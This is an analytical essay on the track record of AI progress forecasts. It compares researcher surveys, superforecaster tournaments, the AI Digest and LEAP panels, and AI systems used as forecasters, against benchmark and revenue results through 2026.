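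*Quickly, There's No Time* argues that the group should have made its November revision months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. It also argues that some people are now overreacting. It puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Revisions alone don't show that a forecast lacks content. But if forecasters use their evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The group has revised its forecasts in both directions, so it passes that simple test.

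The size of the revisions provides a stricter test. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts with probability p and revises it until the outcome is known, the squared changes should add up to p × (1 − p) on average. For a starting probability of 30%, that is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 10%, then to 60%, and finally to 100% when the event happens has a total of 0.45, more than twice the expected amount. One such case could be bad luck, but the same pattern over many questions would show that the forecaster was reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project has too few settled questions for this test.

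Its forecasters have also quickly changed their judgments of their own record. In 2025 the model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for unknown errors. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had, because 2030 now looked closer to the truth. By November he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

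## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

Famous forecasters choose their own questions and wording, which makes their records hard to compare. In a survey or tournament, many people answer the same questions at about the same time, so readers can see what each group expected and which came closest.

### AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which each group saw a 50% chance:

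| Round | Respondents | Year of 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait shrank by 27 years over eight years. All three revisions moved the date earlier, but three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so this alone doesn't prove a bias. The largest shift, 12 years, came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

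Asking a different question changed the forecast date more than eight years between surveys did. AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, and in 2024 the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, but AI Impacts can't account for all of it. The gap was wider in earlier rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, gives 2116 for all occupations, compared with 2164 in the 2022 round.

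The dates also depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a curve to each researcher's answers, which gives a probability for every year, and then averages the curves. If three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 90%, 80% and 10%, the average is 60% but the median is 80%, so a curve of medians would cross 50% in a different year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that switching to medians would change the result a lot, but expresses very little confidence that this would be an improvement.

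For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it used 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to invite. The results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to check. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026. Models could do so by about 2023. In the 2023 round, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment website from scratch, write a song that sounds like a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Models that finish week-long software tasks can probably already build the website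 and fine-tune the model. Both sets of dates were too late, but only by a few years.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 80 experts in these subjects and 89 superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses the two numbers, but the institute's count is almost certainly right, because 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

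Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts in four stages and could win prizes for good arguments as well as accuracy. For events decades away, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully before the outcome is known, but it can't correct a mistake that all the skilled forecasters share.

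The median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those set in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game from at most 100 hours of play. Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views over months of discussion.

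By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
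| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But the same improvements in language models contributed to all four results. If the correlation between the questions is 0.5, together they provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions, and the ratio falls to roughly five.

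The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the questions on which experts had relevant expertise. The experts did worse on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts seem to have expected more change in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI.

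Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the trend.

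The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to identify whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. Participants' long-term forecasts were also sometimes inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100.

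Questions that come due in 2030 will provide another test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%, but only five AI experts answered.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over one year. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict several measures for the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

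| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
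| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The forecast of 1.1 was very close to the actual result, although that result comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven problems. Untested newer models might have scored higher.

The nearly perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were slightly too high. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above the previous record of 2%. The median before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median afterwards was about 10% above it.

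Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some ignored the existing trend and partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. Many knew companies trained their models for this test and expected scores to rise quickly until almost every problem was solved.

The revenue forecast started from an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion. OpenAI's share of that figure dated from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling from the correct baseline would have given $19.2 billion, which was too low because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

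The survey's forecasts of AI's dangers were no better than guessing. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks in three categories. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' forecasting skill, but they underestimated how much models would help people without expertise create biological and similar threats.

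The respondents were an unusual group, since half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 12 years before the date from AI Impacts' survey at about the same time. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later. As in the tournament, short-term accuracy was no guide to whose long-term view was better.

### How wide a range should be

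A median forecast can be accurate even if most forecasters are overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about how well the best AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall within more than half of them. If everyone were well calibrated, about 90% of the ranges would contain the answer. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected dramatic progress and those who expected almost none.

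We can run this kind of test without waiting for 2027, because two ranges that don't overlap can't both be right. But it can't show which people were overconfident, or in which direction they were wrong.

The AI Digest's respondents did much better. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 77% of the time, averaged over seven questions. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% for revenue. Ranges were optional and fewer than half of the respondents gave them, so those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The respondents were also forecasting just one year ahead.

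### The expert panel and an early score

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions roughly once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), known as LEAP, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time of the survey, and to use 7% of the country's electricity. The public's median for working hours was 10%, according to Portfolio. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts, and the experts expected less than the heads of leading AI companies.

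About half of the variance in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the combined forecasts for some quantity have a standard deviation of 10 points, a typical expert's own forecast has a standard deviation of about 7 points (10/√2). Relying on only one expert would therefore understate the panel's overall uncertainty.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with results in October 2026:

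| Measure and date | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
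| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had predicted more progress than most of the panel on both tests. He had expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they almost reached that score four years early. Only 23% of the experts thought models would solve FrontierMath by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

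Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate. He rates experts as better, though they still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders as slightly too optimistic. The ranking doesn't come from a common test, because Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and company leaders mostly made public statements instead of answering the panel's questions.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also biases the results toward finding that people expected too little. A forecast that was too low can be identified as soon as models pass the predicted score, while one that was too high can't be identified until the deadline. Todd's own prediction that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it was still open when he wrote. This bias can't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of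 94%, though it could affect the count of forecasts that were too high or too low.

The same caution applies to the first results for 2026. The AI Digest has run its survey again, but most of the questions can't be resolved until the year ends. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reviews predictions made in January. By early March, the prediction for the 50% time horizon already looked too low. By summer, the forecaster also thought a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a leading mathematics journal had proved wrong, but then found that case more ambiguous.

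Low forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarizes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for AI up to 2030. Respondents expected moderate progress to raise economic growth by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry's specialists expected growth above 4% a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster on LEAP compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because regulation slows adoption in one city after another.

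### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and several groups had forecast when this would happen. The researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey were the furthest off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem of this kind. A year earlier, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers had expected it in 27 years, or about 2050. Their date for mathematics had moved later, while their date for high-level machine intelligence had moved five years earlier.

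The 2054 date also fits poorly with the same survey's 50% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2042. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could surpass every mathematician without yet having solved a problem none of them could solve, but it would be strange for the solution to take another 12 years. One likely reason for the mismatch is that each researcher answered only some of the questions and had no occasion to compare the two dates.

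If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance over the 29 years to 2054 implies about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. The result was therefore a large surprise to the median researcher, but the forecast had not ruled it out.

The LEAP experts were asked an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one. Their median forecast was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Those who gave low probabilities stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate, about 4% a year, implies an 18% chance over five years, close to the median for 2030. But it reflects how often people solve these problems, and there was no such record for AI.

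On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. Under this question's stricter rules, an AI system must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish its proof. A forecaster who expected the proof much later than it came could therefore still look accurate if the journal took several years to publish it.

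### Two common mistakes

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. The first is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast growth halfway between the old trend and the new one. Time horizons, for example, grew 3.3-fold per year on the old trend and 10-fold on the new one, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 5.7-fold. If the faster trend lasts, that forecast is too low by a factor of 1.7 after one year and 3 after two.

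Expecting a return to the average is often sensible, since an unusual result is usually partly luck. It makes less sense when the cause of the change persists, as it did after developers learned to train reasoning models. Farmer and Lafond also found, in their study of older technologies, that one year of unusually fast improvement tends to follow another. Forecasters who lower their estimates towards the long-run average need a reason to think the new cause will weaken.

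Todd's second mistake was to treat percentage scores as if they rose in a straight line. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep doubling as they near 100%, so it is better to work with odds, which roughly double in both cases, from 0.020 to 0.042 and from 0.11 to 0.25.

FrontierMath shows how much this matters. The table uses scores from the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 to forecast the score in September 2026, which was actually 94%. The lower starting score is the record before o3, and the higher one is Epoch AI's own measurement of o3.

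| Score at the end of 2024 | Forecast from a straight line | Forecast from steady growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 18.7% | 57% | 61% |

Using odds removes most of the error with the lower starting score but barely helps with the higher one, because o3's sudden rise is then no longer part of the trend. Even on the right scale, a forecast will be wrong if it treats a jump as a one-time event when more jumps are coming. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

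### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that continually generates new questions about future events, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Hindustan Times reported that a July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested AI had matched superforecasters on an evolving set of questions. On September 5 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

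The cup's questions were about things like the price of oil and the size of a virus outbreak, over about four months. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and success over four months doesn't establish skill at forecasting ten years ahead. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people's short-term accuracy had no clear relation to their long-term views, so there is little reason to assume that an AI system's short-term accuracy is a better guide to its long-term views.

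Developers can improve short-range forecasters by testing them with hindcasts, but long-range skill is harder to test this way. The training data of a 2026 model covers the previous five years, so the model can't make a fair forecast from 2021. A fair test would need a model whose training data ended in 2021, and the models of that time were far weaker. Developers could instead record the forecasts of today's models and wait until 2031, but by then they will have replaced those models many times.

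On questions without a track record, models may also repeat what people have written. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question that AI Impacts had asked researchers about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. According to the paper, the answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the training data, including published surveys of experts, so agreement among the models may be little more informative than a single model's answer. AI forecasters also made the same mistake as the leading human forecasters about the Millennium problems in the summer of 2026.

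Low cost may be more useful for long-range questions than extra accuracy. Forecasts from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company, FutureSearch, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, researchers can ask thousands of related questions and look for contradictions, such as a lower probability that an event happens by 2100 than by 2070. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, though consistent forecasts can be wrong too. Researchers can also repeat the questions each week to see which news changes the answers.

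Nobody knows how far ahead better forecasters could predict. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters judged events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Another fivefold gain would extend this range to about four years, which would cover many disputes about AI research but not forecasts for the 2040s. In some subjects, no amount of skill can extend forecasts past a certain point. Weather forecasts, for example, become useless after about 15 days because small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so quickly. No one has calculated a similar limit for technology.
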